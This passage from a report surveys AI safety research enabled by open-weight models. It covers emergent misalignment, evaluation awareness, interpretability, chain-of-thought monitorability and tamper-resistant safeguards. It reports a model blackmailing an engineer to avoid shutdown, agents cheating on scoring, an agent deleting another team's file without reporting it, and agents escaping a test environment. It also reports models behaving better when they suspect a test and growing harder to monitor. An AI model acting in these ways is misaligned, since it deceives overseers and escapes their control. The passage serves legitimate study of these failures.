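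Researchers who have a model's weights can record its activations (the numbers that pass through its layers as it works) and alter them to see how its answers change. They can also fine-tune the model in any way they like. Tse and colleagues point out that some research on alignment and interpretability (how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour) needs this access, which an ordinary paid service doesn't provide. Experiments on downloaded weights are also easier to repeat, because the developer can't change or withdraw a copy that researchers already have.

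The training data and checkpoints let researchers study how a behaviour began. They can test successive versions of the model, search the text it learned from, or go back to a checkpoint and continue training on different text.

| What the researcher has | What the researcher can do | A question this opens |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Test the finished model from outside | How often does the model give harmful advice? |
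| Weights | Read and change activations, fine-tune freely | What inside the model causes the harmful advice? |
| Weights, training data and checkpoints | Follow the model through training, retrain it on altered text | When did the model start giving harmful advice, and what did it learn it from? |

Staff at closed labs have all of this for their own models, and some labs give selected outside evaluators more access than the public gets. Everyone else depends on what developers publish.

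### Watching behaviour form during training

*Pythia* (2023) describes EleutherAI's Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained them all on the same public text in the same order, so researchers could compare small and large models without differences in training data affecting the results. It also published 154 checkpoints of each model.

One of the first experiments examined gender bias. Researchers had often compared a model's biases with statistics about its training text, but they generally couldn't change the text and train the model again. EleutherAI's team went back to a late checkpoint, replaced masculine pronouns in the remaining text with feminine ones, and continued training. The resulting models showed less gender bias. This is stronger evidence that the text affects the bias than a correlation would be, because the team changed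 only the text.

Pythia models are base models, so researchers can't use them to study how post-training affects behaviour. They can use Olmo 3, because Ai2 also published checkpoints from its post-training stages. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses 16 of these checkpoints to study whether reinforcement learning makes a model seek power. Instrumental convergence is the idea that an AI with almost any goal will seek resources and influence, because they help with most goals. The study tests a 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model on the same 76 tasks after supervised fine-tuning, after preference tuning, and at 14 points in reinforcement learning. An AI judge scores every answer from 0 to 1, and a second judge from another company scores them again. The tasks, instructions and scoring stay the same throughout, so any change in the score must come from the training.

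Bharadwaj and Kirk used Olmo 3 in a similar way to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises their results. During pretraining, the model almost never mentioned being tested. Supervised fine-tuning made such remarks much more common, preference tuning suppressed them, and reinforcement learning brought them back. Aranguri and Bloom had earlier found that extending only the reinforcement learning stage roughly doubled such remarks.

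These results matter because a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. On one safety test, Aranguri and Bloom found that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, refused more requests because it suspected it was being tested. If reinforcement learning makes models more suspicious, safety scores may become less reliable as developers do more of it. Counting a model's remarks about being tested can also miss part of the problem. In another experiment, models trained on documents about how safety tests work scored better on those tests without ever mentioning them.

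### Reading individual neurons

A language model's layers contain many thousands of units called neurons. Each neuron calculates one number, its activation, and adds a fixed pattern, scaled by that number, to the signal passing through the model. If researchers knew what each neuron did, they could look for dangerous behaviour directly instead of waiting for it to appear in an answer.

For years many researchers thought it was hopeless to interpret a network by studying individual neurons, because neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. Researchers therefore trained a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to separate the activations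 into cleaner "features", and studied those instead.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on interpreting individual neurons too early. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many neurons that look muddled started with one idea and expanded to related ones. One began by detecting the letters "iy", then detected "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

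The 90% figure comes from preliminary checks. Cammarata cautions that it depends on the threshold below which researchers ignore weak activations, and on what counts as one job for a neuron. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other sea voyages and to steam engines, which some people would call one job and others three.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give firmer measurements from a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the parts of the network that handle each token raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of what each neuron did. Using only the description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire. The comparison passages were random text, which is easier to rule out than text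 on a similar subject.

Because the model was open, outsiders could test the claim quickly. Eighteen days later, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported a similar experiment on 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in error, and the largest had to keep 21.5%. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 286,000, compared with about 14,000 for the smallest. Anyone trying to explain one of a larger model's answers therefore has far more neurons to examine. The post doesn't test Cammarata's 90% estimate, which concerns what neurons mean rather than how many a model needs.

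Researchers at closed labs also use open models for this work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron adds the name "John" in response to both a question about password-cracking software (John the Ripper) and one about the fourth Gospel (John the Evangelist). Judged only by what makes it fire, the neuron would seem to represent two unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that explanations built from neurons could be as compact as those built from a sparse autoencoder's features.

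In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), the same researchers tried using neurons for safety. Selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a fine-tuned model. That kind of check is useful to anyone who downloads an open-weight model that a stranger has altered.

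### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as they expected. But it also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and it sometimes argued that AI should enslave humans. Fine-tuning on matching examples of secure code didn't cause this behavior. The researchers called it emergent misalignment and also saw it in an open-weight Qwen model.

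Emergent misalignment differs from a jailbreak. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that an affected model can still refuse openly harmful requests. The harm appears in its answers to ordinary questions.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI's Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first found that the training data didn't have to be code. Fine-tuning on wrong advice about any of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, also made the model broadly malicious. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

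They then used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. Out of 2.1 million features, they found ten that strongly controlled the behaviour. They called the strongest one a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it suppressed the malice in the fine-tuned models. This suggested that GPT-4o had already learned to represent a nasty character from its pretraining text, and that the narrow fine-tuning activated it.

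Only OpenAI could run that experiment, because no one else had GPT-4o's weights. Outsiders who wanted to check the explanation had to examine the internals of other models.

Turner and colleagues soon produced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, some with fewer than a billion weights. A single rank-1 LoRA update could be enough. Such an update is the product of one column and one row, so for a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, training adjusts 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Researchers could now produce the effect with little compute and look for its cause in a very small change to the model.

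In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated OpenAI's analysis on four open-weight models. They fine-tuned each model on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful answers in one field, asked it eight questions unrelated to that field 30 times each, and had another model judge the answers. The table shows the share of answers that were coherent but misaligned.

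| Model | Trained on medical answers | Trained on legal answers | Trained on security answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |

Models that had trained on good answers in the same fields gave at most one misaligned answer in 240.

Vetter and colleagues then tested individual features by steering. If h is the model's activation at some layer and d is the direction that represents a feature, steering replaces h with

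h′ = h + αd

where α sets the strength. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. One feature in Gemma 3 27B, which normally responds to attempts to jailbreak a model into an "evil" mode, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time in a model that had received no harmful training. Steering in the other direction brought some misaligned models down to about 1%. Randomly chosen features almost never had such effects. This supports OpenAI's explanation, most clearly in Google's Gemma models. In Llama and Qwen, fewer features could produce misalignment.

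If the features behind a model's bad character form in pretraining, some of the pretraining text should activate them. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents and found that the strongest matches were stories about villains, domination and harmful power. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that an AI wrote from the same material did. So the form of the examples, or something about AI-written text, matters as well as the subject.

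Researchers can't trace a feature to the text that created it from a model's weights alone. None of the three developers has published its training data, so Vetter and colleagues had to search a public collection instead, where they could find only text that activated the feature.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) found that the spread of misalignment is fairly predictable. Before any harmful training, the researchers recorded a model's activations on the training examples and on 822 test questions. After training, the model gave more malicious answers to questions whose activations had been closer to the average training example. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) also found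 that activations before fine-tuning could help predict a model's score afterwards. Before training on a new dataset, a developer might use such measurements to find the questions most likely to draw malicious answers afterwards.

Li and colleagues also challenge the idea that the model switches to an evil character. When they instructed a model to act evil, its malice did not vary with distance in this way. They also found that the direction linked to misalignment depends on the training data. In a 32-billion-weight Olmo model, bad medical advice and bad financial advice produced very similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. The directions for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

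The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Steering shows that a persona feature can cause bad behaviour, but it doesn't show that every harmful dataset works through the same feature. Li's result means that a monitor built to detect one form of emergent misalignment could miss another.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that about 200 good examples were enough to suppress misalignment in a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad and good financial advice to misalign and realign it. At first, 40 good examples seemed to fix the model and even protect it from a second round of bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and bad training could misalign the model again. OpenAI's result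 may not have this flaw, but it needs to be checked for it.

The open studies confirmed the effect in many models, traced some of its causes and found limits to the first explanation. Closed labs could have done all this on their own models, but outside researchers had reason to look for mistakes in the earlier work, and open weights let them do so without anyone's permission.

### AI agents that improve small models

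Researchers can also use open models to test ways of preventing bad behaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this work to AI agents. The study came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, but most of the models to be improved were small open ones from Alibaba, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Ai2, with 2 to 7 billion weights.

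The agents worked on ten problems, one at a time: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and concealed uncertainty. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading earlier research, proposing training methods and sharing their results. They could train the model for about 30 minutes per attempt on one Nvidia H200 chip. The rules barred them from copying a stronger model's answers or training on the test questions.

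Each problem had three to five tests. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each test:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

They then combined the shares with a geometric mean, which rewards even progress across the tests. If a method closed 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another, an ordinary average would give 50%, but the geometric mean gives 30%. A method that made no progress on one or more tests scored zero. They disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

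For all ten problems, the leading method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. Gains persisted when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

They also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems, giving each researcher up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. As Chen and colleagues also point out, this doesn't show that the agents are better researchers, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each agent result was the best of about 150 attempts. It is more telling that agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

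Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported as successes came from those attempts.

Small open models made such a large search affordable. At half an hour each, 1,601 attempts would take about 800 chip-hours, or about $1,600 at the $2 an hour that Ai2 assumed for an older chip. The code and tests are public, so a university could repeat much of the work. It would still have to pay for the agents, which ran on a closed model and cost about $4 an hour each.

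The method needs problems where a test can measure success. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research can't be measured this way. On tasks where even experts struggle to judge an answer, AI agents doing research could make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and people could become confident that a dangerous model was safe. Chen and colleagues chose measurable problems partly for this reason, so their success is weak evidence that the method would work on harder ones.

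### Whether results carry over to larger models

An experiment on a model with 2 billion weights may be a poor guide to one with trillions. The larger model can do things the smaller one can't, and its developer may have trained it very differently. Most research on fully open models faces this objection, and the evidence for it is mixed.

Some findings from open models also hold for proprietary ones. In 2023, jailbreak strings that researchers computed from the weights of Vicuna and other small open-weight models also worked against GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Emergent misalignment appears both in GPT-4o and in models with fewer than a billion weights, and the jailbreak feature in Gemma 3 27B resembles GPT-4o's toxic persona feature. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results are better evidence that emergent misalignment occurs across model sizes than of how today's strongest models would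 behave.

Chen and colleagues came closest to a test on a current closed model. They asked agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The agents had to search afresh, and they could write training examples but not invent training methods. The result therefore shows that the general approach can work on a much stronger model, but not whether the methods found on small models would work there. The agents also optimised for the same kind of audit that produced the final score, so 65% may be too high.

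Interpretability research shows the risk of relying on small or old models most clearly, because much of the belief that neurons are unreadable came from them. In 2023, when Anthropic's researchers rated neurons in a single-layer language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for clarity. An image model that had puzzled researchers had almost no readable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later design improvements, without making it larger or changing its data, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If Cammarata is right, a defect in early models helped mislead the field for years. Interpretability tools have also improved since then, so flaws in the models may not fully explain why their neurons seemed unreadable.

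Researchers also can't use small models to study problems those models don't have. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may be too minor in weak models for anyone to have written a test for them, and that others may appear only when an agent works for days. They didn't check whether their improvements survive long reinforcement learning, which is now a large part of how developers train frontier models.

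The objection is weaker now that open-weight models trail the frontier by only a short time. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier, and Cammarata reports similar results for Kimi K3 and Qwen3-32B. However, such work needs expensive hardware.

The largest open-weight models also come without their training data. Researchers can therefore look inside a model near the frontier, or follow a model through its whole training, but so far they can't do both with the same one. Apertus, one of the larger fully open models, has 70 billion weights, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3. Marin's 535-billion-weight model could let researchers trace how a behaviour forms in a model much closer in size to the leading open-weight ones.

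## Safety research at proprietary labs and at open-weight developers

Staff at a closed lab can study a frontier model while it trains, months before the public sees it, and later study how customers use it. Open-weight developers see much less of how people use their models, so Tse and colleagues suggest looking for indirect signs, including abuse of similar closed models and altered copies on public websites.

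Some behaviour is visible only during training. In *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model*, OpenAI describes a model that sometimes considered, during reinforcement learning, how its actions might shape later models. It avoided some actions because training might reinforce them, and at other times asked for its output to be left out of training. Someone with only the finished weights would have no record of this.

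### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers put models from several companies into fictional ethical dilemmas. Some, including Claude 4, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates the cause and tests several ways of removing it.

Kutasov and colleagues blame this behaviour mainly on a gap in Claude's safety training, rather than on training that accidentally rewarded it or a bad lesson learned from unrelated tasks. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of ordinary chats, while the test gave the model tools and let it act alone. They think Claude took the prompt in that unfamiliar setting for the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in stories often do. In one test, the AI misbehaved much more when they gave it a name other than Claude.

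They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. The table shows how often it misbehaved afterwards, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists temptation in similar dilemmas | About 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more explicit ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
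| More examples with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

To get training examples with better reasoning, the researchers told the model writing the examples to be open about its uncertainty and to leave final decisions to people. They deleted these instructions before training, so Claude learned to reason this way without being told to.

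The advice examples look least like the test. In them, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so Claude could not have passed the test by memorising what to do. The model trained on these examples also did best on a broader audit. By contrast, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5.

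The quality of the answers affected the results. In the last step of preparing the advice examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Skipping this step raised the rate from about 1% to 19%. In other experiments, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning in a smaller Claude model.

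Little of this required a frontier model. Most experiments used Sonnet 4 or Haiku 4.5, neither new by May 2026, and outsiders could try the same methods on Olmo 3. But outsiders did not know what Claude's safety training contained, which was the information that pointed to the gap, and they could not put a remedy into a widely used product. Anthropic has used these methods on every Claude model released since Opus 4.5, but it published them more than five months after that model came out. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other developers may get different results with their own base models and training systems.

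### Whether a model's reasoning stays readable

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Developers check it for signs that the model is cheating or planning harm, often using a second AI model. OpenAI relies on such checks when it argues that a system is safe. The checks work only if the model needs to write down the reasoning that matters and doesn't disguise it.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) examines what could undermine these checks at OpenAI. It measures how much a model can do without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what its written reasoning looks like. A model that is good at either could misbehave and leave less evidence.

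The first ability improved as base models got better at predicting text. Researchers measure this by perplexity. If a model gives the N correct tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that always assigned the correct token a 10% probability would have a perplexity of 10, and lower perplexity is better. Some changes to a model's architecture had the same effect as lower perplexity. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the reasoning. Wang, Low and colleagues call both measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

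This result is awkward for every developer, open or closed, because pretraining is designed to lower perplexity. OpenAI had reported in March that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning and that more post-training made them worse at it, but this result makes that finding less reassuring.

Some released models are already harder to monitor. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models, but that its reasoning was still legible. Press reports suggested that Astra has a "looped" design that lets it do more reasoning before it writes anything. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this, and outsiders can't verify it without the model's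 weights.

Open-weight developers can still do part of the research on monitoring models' reasoning. In April OpenAI published most of its monitoring test sets, with code, as Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) report a training method that rewards reasoning that is informative about the model's answer. The method made reasoning easier to monitor in three models whose earlier training had made it less revealing. But only the labs can supply figures for their own base models. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) urges every frontier lab to publish how its models' perplexity relates to what they can do without written reasoning, as OpenAI has.

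Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of its reasoning, which is an advantage for safety research. But the developers' reports often don't make clear whether training rewarded or penalized the reasoning itself. Such training could make the reasoning look more harmless than it is.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Two labs have recently given outside evaluators much deeper access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to that of its employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

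OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with Goodfire and with the evaluation groups Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a publication delay.

These arrangements let outsiders check claims they previously had to take on trust. They help other researchers less, because redactions can remove the information needed to judge a conclusion, as they did in METR's report on AI research at Anthropic. Without that information, readers can't repeat METR's analysis and can only trust its judgement.

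The comparison with bank examiners also makes the arrangement look stronger than it is. Bank examiners work for a regulator and have legal authority, while METR is at Anthropic by agreement. A few chosen organisations also can't pursue as many questions as the many researchers who download open weights. The teams that found the limits of OpenAI's account of emergent misalignment didn't need OpenAI's approval.

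### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

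The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from openly disagreeing about safety.

A company can have good reasons to punish leaks, even leaks to a trusted evaluator, and outsiders can't tell from these accounts what the researchers shared. But an evaluator working inside a company learns much of what it knows from staff. Whichever account is right, if employees think they could be fired for talking to METR, its access is less useful than the agreement suggests.

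Later events give some support to OpenAI's side. A month after the dismissals, it published the study by Wang, Low and colleagues, even though the conclusion is unwelcome for a company that relies on reading its models' reasoning. Korbak is a co-author, with a note that the work was done at OpenAI. The company also chose METR as one of its assessors that month. OpenAI was therefore still willing to publish bad news and work with METR, but this doesn't show how free its staff feel to speak.

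### What open-weight developers report

Open-weight developers' safety work is harder to assess because many of them write little about it. Casper and colleagues read the technical report for the most popular model from each of the ten organisations whose 2025 models were downloaded most from Hugging Face. They looked for five measures that matter especially once weights are public: removing harmful material from training data, training the model to resist tampering, testing tampered versions, releasing in stages, and making copies traceable. Only two of the five appear in any of the reports, and the table covers those two.

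| Model | Developer | Removing harmful data | Testing tampered versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No mention | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| Nemotron-Nano | Nvidia | A paragraph | No mention |
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | A section | No mention |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | A paragraph | No mention |
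| EXAONE Deep | LG | No mention | No mention |
| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.AI | No mention | No mention |

Only OpenAI, which keeps its best models closed, reported testing tampered versions. Before releasing gpt-oss, its researchers fine-tuned the model for biological and cyber misuse. They compared the fine-tuned versions with other open and closed models to estimate how much danger the release would add.

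The table includes only measures that developers reported, and Casper and colleagues stress that a developer may have taken a measure without mentioning it. It also leaves out ordinary safety training and separate filter models, which Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have all published. The researchers suspect that companies have little commercial reason to work on safeguards for open weights. Some major open-weight developers don't consistently promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety testers, and some create legal or technical obstacles to testing.

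Z.AI, at least, has changed its practice since then. Its report on GLM-4.5 mentions none of the five measures, but in August 2026 it released GLM-5.3 in stages because of the model's potential for misuse. Vetted security partners tested the model first, Z.AI then widened access through its service, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

The framework that Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI turns this into general advice. Tse and colleagues divide models into three zones. Developers can publish the weights of a green model with ordinary documentation and follow-up, need to stage or restrict the release of a yellow one, and should hold back a red one. To choose a zone, developers must consider what a skilled attacker could get from the model by changing it, so the framework treats testing maliciously fine-tuned versions as necessary. It also recommends more cautious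 limits for open-weight models than for closed ones.

These rules are sensible but voluntary, and they call for an overall judgement instead of a fixed test, so a developer in a hurry could find reasons to choose green. The framework also leaves loss of control, the danger behind much of Anthropic's and OpenAI's research, to a companion document. Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes that danger worse, though a developer couldn't withdraw published weights if the model turned out to be deceptive.

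### How the models behave as released

Safety research should eventually affect how models behave. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) compared 72 models as the controller of a simulated hospital robot. Each prompt gave the model a description of a patient's room, a list of 11 actions the robot could take, and one of 270 harmful instructions. One instruction told the robot to ignore an emergency alarm, and another told it to give a patient medicine labelled for someone else. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

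The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones. Claude models averaged 13.5%, Gemini 28.0% and GPT 36.9%, compared with 63.4% for Qwen, 64.4% for Gemma and 80.7% for Llama.

Size and age explain part of this gap. The open-weight models had as few as 0.6 billion weights, and 17 of the 46 belonged to the Llama family, whose versions in this study date from 2024. Nakao and Takemoto estimated both effects from 45 open-weight models:

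violation rate = 0.692 − 0.105s − 0.130d

Here s and d are the numbers of standard deviations by which a model is larger (on a logarithmic scale) and newer than average. A model one standard deviation above average on both would have a rate of about 46%. To match the median proprietary model, a model would have to be nearly two standard deviations above average on both.

Differences in age can't fully explain the gap, because proprietary models did better than open-weight models released at about the same time. Size might explain much of the rest, but companies don't publish the sizes of their closed models, so outsiders can't check. Google's results show how misleading it can be to compare proprietary and open-weight models. Its Gemini models broke the rules less than half as often as its Gemma models. Google presumably knows as much about safety when it trains Gemma, but Gemma models are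 much smaller than the largest models in the study.

The open-weight group also included 14 models that others had fine-tuned for medicine, but on average these were about as safe as the models they came from. The proprietary models' good results mostly didn't come from refusing everything, although Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of harmless instructions and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 46.3%. A more serious weakness of the study is that OpenAI's models wrote the instructions and judged the answers, while the researchers checked only 45 answers themselves.

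The size of the gap may matter more to a hospital than its cause. Privacy rules often push hospitals to run models on their own machines, which limits them to open-weight models, and small ones are the easiest to run. Adding a reminder to behave responsibly lowered the average violation rate among the 17 worst models only from 90.1% to 84.6%.

Results for AI agents also depend on the software around the model. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, found that an agent built on the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro was the easiest for its own user to misuse, with attacks succeeding 59.6% of the time. When attackers instead hid instructions in the material an agent worked with, they succeeded most often against an agent built with Google's agent software, at 55.7%. These figures compare complete agents, so they don't isolate the effect of the model.

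A newer test of current models measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It is part of a public tracker that the security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it.

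| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All six models are closed. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.AI and Moonshot were among the worst of the 20 tested, but that Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were worse. So closed weights don't guarantee good behaviour, and even Google's two models differ by almost 55 percentage points.

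Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places, and both companies have studied cheating closely. Anthropic reported in August that models which learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. OpenAI had a serious failure in July, when its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Research on cheating may have helped these companies reduce it, but we can't tell from the ranking alone, because they also differ from other developers in other ways. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps its test questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train for them but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the scenarios are fair.

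## Whether safeguards survive when anyone can change the weights

The hospital-robot and cheating tests examined models as their developers released them. Once the weights are public, other people can change how a model behaves, so a model that did well in these tests may do worse after it is modified.

The filters, account checks and monitoring that protect a closed model run on its maker's servers, so someone who downloads a model's weights gets none of them. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but whoever runs the model can leave it out. Tse and colleagues think such filters still prevent accidents and deter people with little skill.

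That leaves the safeguards inside the model, mainly its training to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning can weaken these too, sometimes by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which ordinary, widely used training data weakened a model's refusals. But the 14 medical versions in the hospital-robot study were on average about as safe as the models they came from.

Because enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, Casper and colleagues aim only to make harmful changes "sufficiently onerous". An attacker would then need more computing power, skill or data than the result is worth. But only one attacker has to do this work, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered copy for people with no special skill to download.

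### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can try to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights. The researchers trained models of the same design from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, but for some models they used text without material on biology that might help someone make a weapon.

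The full filter works in two stages. An AI model first compiled a list of specialist terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. A program then searched the training text for these terms and approved about 92% of documents because they contained too few of them. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, identified which of the rest were really about the dangerous topics. Running the classifier took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, which would cost less than $6,000 at Ai2's $2 per chip-hour. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded everything the word list caught, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and included some harmless biology.

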